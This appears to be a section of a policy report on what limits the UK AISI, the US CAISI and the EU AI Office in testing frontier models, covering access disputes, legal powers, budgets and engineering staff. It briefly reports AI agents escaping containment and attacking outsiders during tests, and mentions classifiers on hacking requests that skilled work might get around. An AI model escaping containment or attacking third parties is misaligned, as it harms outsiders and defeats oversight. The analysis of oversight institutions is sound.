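On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

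The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper reports, so AISI may have gone without some models for longer. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first missed model on 9 September, two weeks before the White House request became public. Anthropic had released that model on 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal. It is less clear whether the companies withheld the three models they launched on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company had confirmed doing so when Kelly asked for *OpenAI and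 Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

AISI's engineering had little to do with why it lost access to Mythos 5.1. AISI has far more technical staff than most evaluators, but Anthropic restricted access by nationality, announcing that it would be limited to "a set of U.S. organizations". METR, an American nonprofit, tested the model before release.

AISI could still have tested Claude Fable 5.1, which went on general release, like any other customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable as the same model as Mythos with stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. But Fable's classifiers block many hacking requests, so the results would probably have understated what Mythos could do. Getting around those classifiers would have taken skilled work, and Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical way past them.

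The dispute also overlapped with the pause:

| Period in 2026 | AISI's highest-risk cyber tests | Early access to new American models |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July to 31 August | Paused | No general restriction reported, but AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 |
| 1 to 23 September | Paused | Mythos 5.1 still unavailable |
| 24 to 30 September | Paused | White House request public |
| 1 to 11 October | Mostly able to resume | Request apparently still in force |
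| After 11 October | Mostly able to resume | Restored |

In September, AISI's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold for repairs, so running them on Mythos 5.1 would have required both finishing the repairs early and getting access to the model. The engineering work held these tests up for nine weeks, while access was the only known obstacle for about ten days in October. For biology and other subjects that the pause didn't affect, the only obstacle that outsiders know of was lack of access to the models.

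The best argument that engineering limits AISI is that developers usually give it their models. An interruption like September's is rare, whereas AISI has to tune scaffolds and read logs for every model it receives. Several models often arrive close together, and ten more engineers would help whenever that happens.

However, losing access to a model can leave AISI with almost no findings on it, whereas a shortage of engineers usually makes the findings less thorough. Losing access also seems to be a recurring risk. Stan notes that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If the US government did this with every important model, AISI could double its engineering staff and still learn little more about the models that worried it most.

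A British law on access would only partly solve the problem. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, and most developers would probably comply. But that condition wouldn't apply to a model offered only to American organisations, so AISI would still depend on good relations with the US government for access to the most restricted models.

### CAISI and the decisions made without it

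CAISI had little trouble getting models. It reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had also updated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It could therefore expect to test models from all the leading American developers except Meta.

CAISI's test results seem to have had little effect on the government's largest decisions. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, CAISI had apparently tested the model only days earlier. Transformer attributes the outcome to a power struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders, and concludes that CAISI's tests mattered little.

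CAISI was also peripheral to the decision about GPT-5.6. In June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

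For a while, companies weren't sure which agency was directing AI policy, because the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the controls on Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, according to a CNN report on the website of local station KEYT. President Trump had signed an executive order that month asking developers to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo. By August, the White House had drafted a framework for these voluntary reviews but planned to show it only to companies that might take part, Fortune (2026) reported.

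Transformer reports that in June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The ban may not have covered foreign models, because CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But the ban makes CAISI's engineering capacity much harder to judge, because outsiders would no longer notice if its tests of American models were late or narrow.

The engineering claim, as defined at the start, is about what governments find out, so this political weakness is a poor argument against it. CAISI could produce excellent findings even if the president's advisers ignored them. But the weakness does make hiring engineers less valuable, because a more accurate score for Mythos 5 will not lead to a better decision about the model if nobody with authority uses the tests.

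Some evidence suggests that CAISI finds fewer vulnerabilities than it could. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Both institutes had agreements with both developers, so access alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But CAISI may have reported some flaws through secret channels, and the developers chose what to list.

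Transformer also describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. If so, CAISI's problem is the number of engineers rather than their skill, and that number depends on its budget. Its recruitment is closed, which suggests that it lacks money or permission to hire. No one can tell whether it would also struggle to find engineers until it advertises funded posts.

Congress could give CAISI more money and a legal mandate. A bill that went through the House Science Committee in June would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed at the time. A separate draft would authorise $100 million. A legal mandate would make the center harder for a president to sideline, though it would not oblige the White House to follow CAISI's advice. The extra stability might also attract engineers.

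### What the EU AI Office has done with its powers

The EU AI Office has the legal power that AISI and CAISI lack. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can demand from a developer when it evaluates a model:

- access through an interface or from inside the company;
- source code and model weights;
- access to the computers that host the model;
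- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test.

The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the evaluation, which would help keep private test tasks secret. A developer that refuses access can face a fine, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The Office began in late August by asking some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

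The Office then turned to the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model escaped containment. They also had to describe what they had since changed in their safety and security practices.

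Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission may have asked for access to another developer's model without announcing it.

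The AI Act gives the Office reason to move slowly, so its unused access may not be due to a shortage of engineers. Christoph explains that the Office can evaluate a model when the information a developer has supplied is not enough, or when the scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk. It therefore makes sense for the Office to finish reading the replies before it asks for a model. In an FAQ, the European Commission also says that it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fall short.

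The law may be the main obstacle in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents attacked outsiders during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. Hiring more engineers would not resolve that doubt. The exemption should matter much less if the Office wants to test a model that is already on sale.

Other evidence does point to limited capacity. The Commission says it has established the necessary "structures and competencies", yet in late November the scientific panel was still deciding the scope of its work on evaluations. The Office was also asking outside experts how embedded evaluations should work, in which independent evaluators spend an extended period inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The Commission planned a workshop for January 2027 on basic questions such as which evaluators would be qualified,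 how long they should stay and what they could publish. Asking these questions suggests that the Office was not about to send in a team, though it isn't a sign of incompetence, since few evaluators anywhere have answered them.

Using the legal power also takes engineering skill. A decision to demand access has to specify the technical means, the components and the time limit, and it can set minimum requirements for response time and the number of simultaneous requests. An agent test with 300 runs, each needing 200 calls to the model, makes 60,000 calls. If an official asked for an interface that allows ten requests a minute, the test would take more than four days. At 1,000 requests a minute, the connection would no longer be what limits the test's speed. Someone who has run such tests would know to ask for the higher limit, but a lawyer working alone might not.

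The Office can appoint independent experts to do the testing, but it must first consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer over at least the past 12 months. Evaluators often gain their experience by working for developers, so this rule could raise doubts about some of the best candidates. Christoph thought the pool of qualified independent evaluators was even thinner than the Office's own staff.

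So engineering is more likely to be the next limit for the EU AI Office than for the other two bodies, but the evidence is still mostly indirect. A good test will come if the Commission finds a developer's answers inadequate and the law clearly covers the model. If the Office then spends months preparing a request for access, or gets a model and tests it only on public benchmarks, the most likely explanation will be a lack of engineers. If it orders a thorough evaluation within a few weeks, the slow start was probably a legal or political choice.

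### How the limits compare

| Limit | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Usually good, but voluntary and vulnerable to US decisions | Good, through voluntary agreements | Can demand it |
| Legal power | Cannot compel developers | Cannot compel developers | Strong, but disputed for incidents during research |
| Political standing | Fairly strong in Britain | Weak in 2026 | Little tested so far |
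| Money | Best funded of the three | Severe shortage | Growth depends on the 2027 budget |
| Computing power | Priority use of a national supercomputer | No clear sign of a shortage | No clear sign of a shortage |
| Time before release | Often short | 30 days under the voluntary order | Can evaluate after release |
| Engineers | Stretched when several models arrive together | Too few, probably for lack of money | Probably too few for regular agent tests |

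Of the possible limits other than engineering, computing power is the least likely to bind first in tests of closed models. A thousand Zero Energy runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost $168,000, less than 2% of even CAISI's small budget. Computing power could matter more for an evaluator that wanted to host and retrain large open-weight models.

Time before release is a more serious limit, and engineers can only partly overcome it. The 30 days in the American order would be enough for the automated tests and elicitation in AISI's early plan, but probably not for all the work with outside experts and human volunteers. More engineers could prepare the test harness before the model arrived and test several subject areas at once, but they couldn't shorten a month-long study with human volunteers to a week.

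One evaluator's shortage of engineers can also leave another without access to models. Under the rule the White House wanted in September, how long AISI in London waits depends on how fast US reviewers work. It is unclear which agencies did the reviews, but if CAISI did them, a few more engineers there might have helped AISI more than hiring as many itself.
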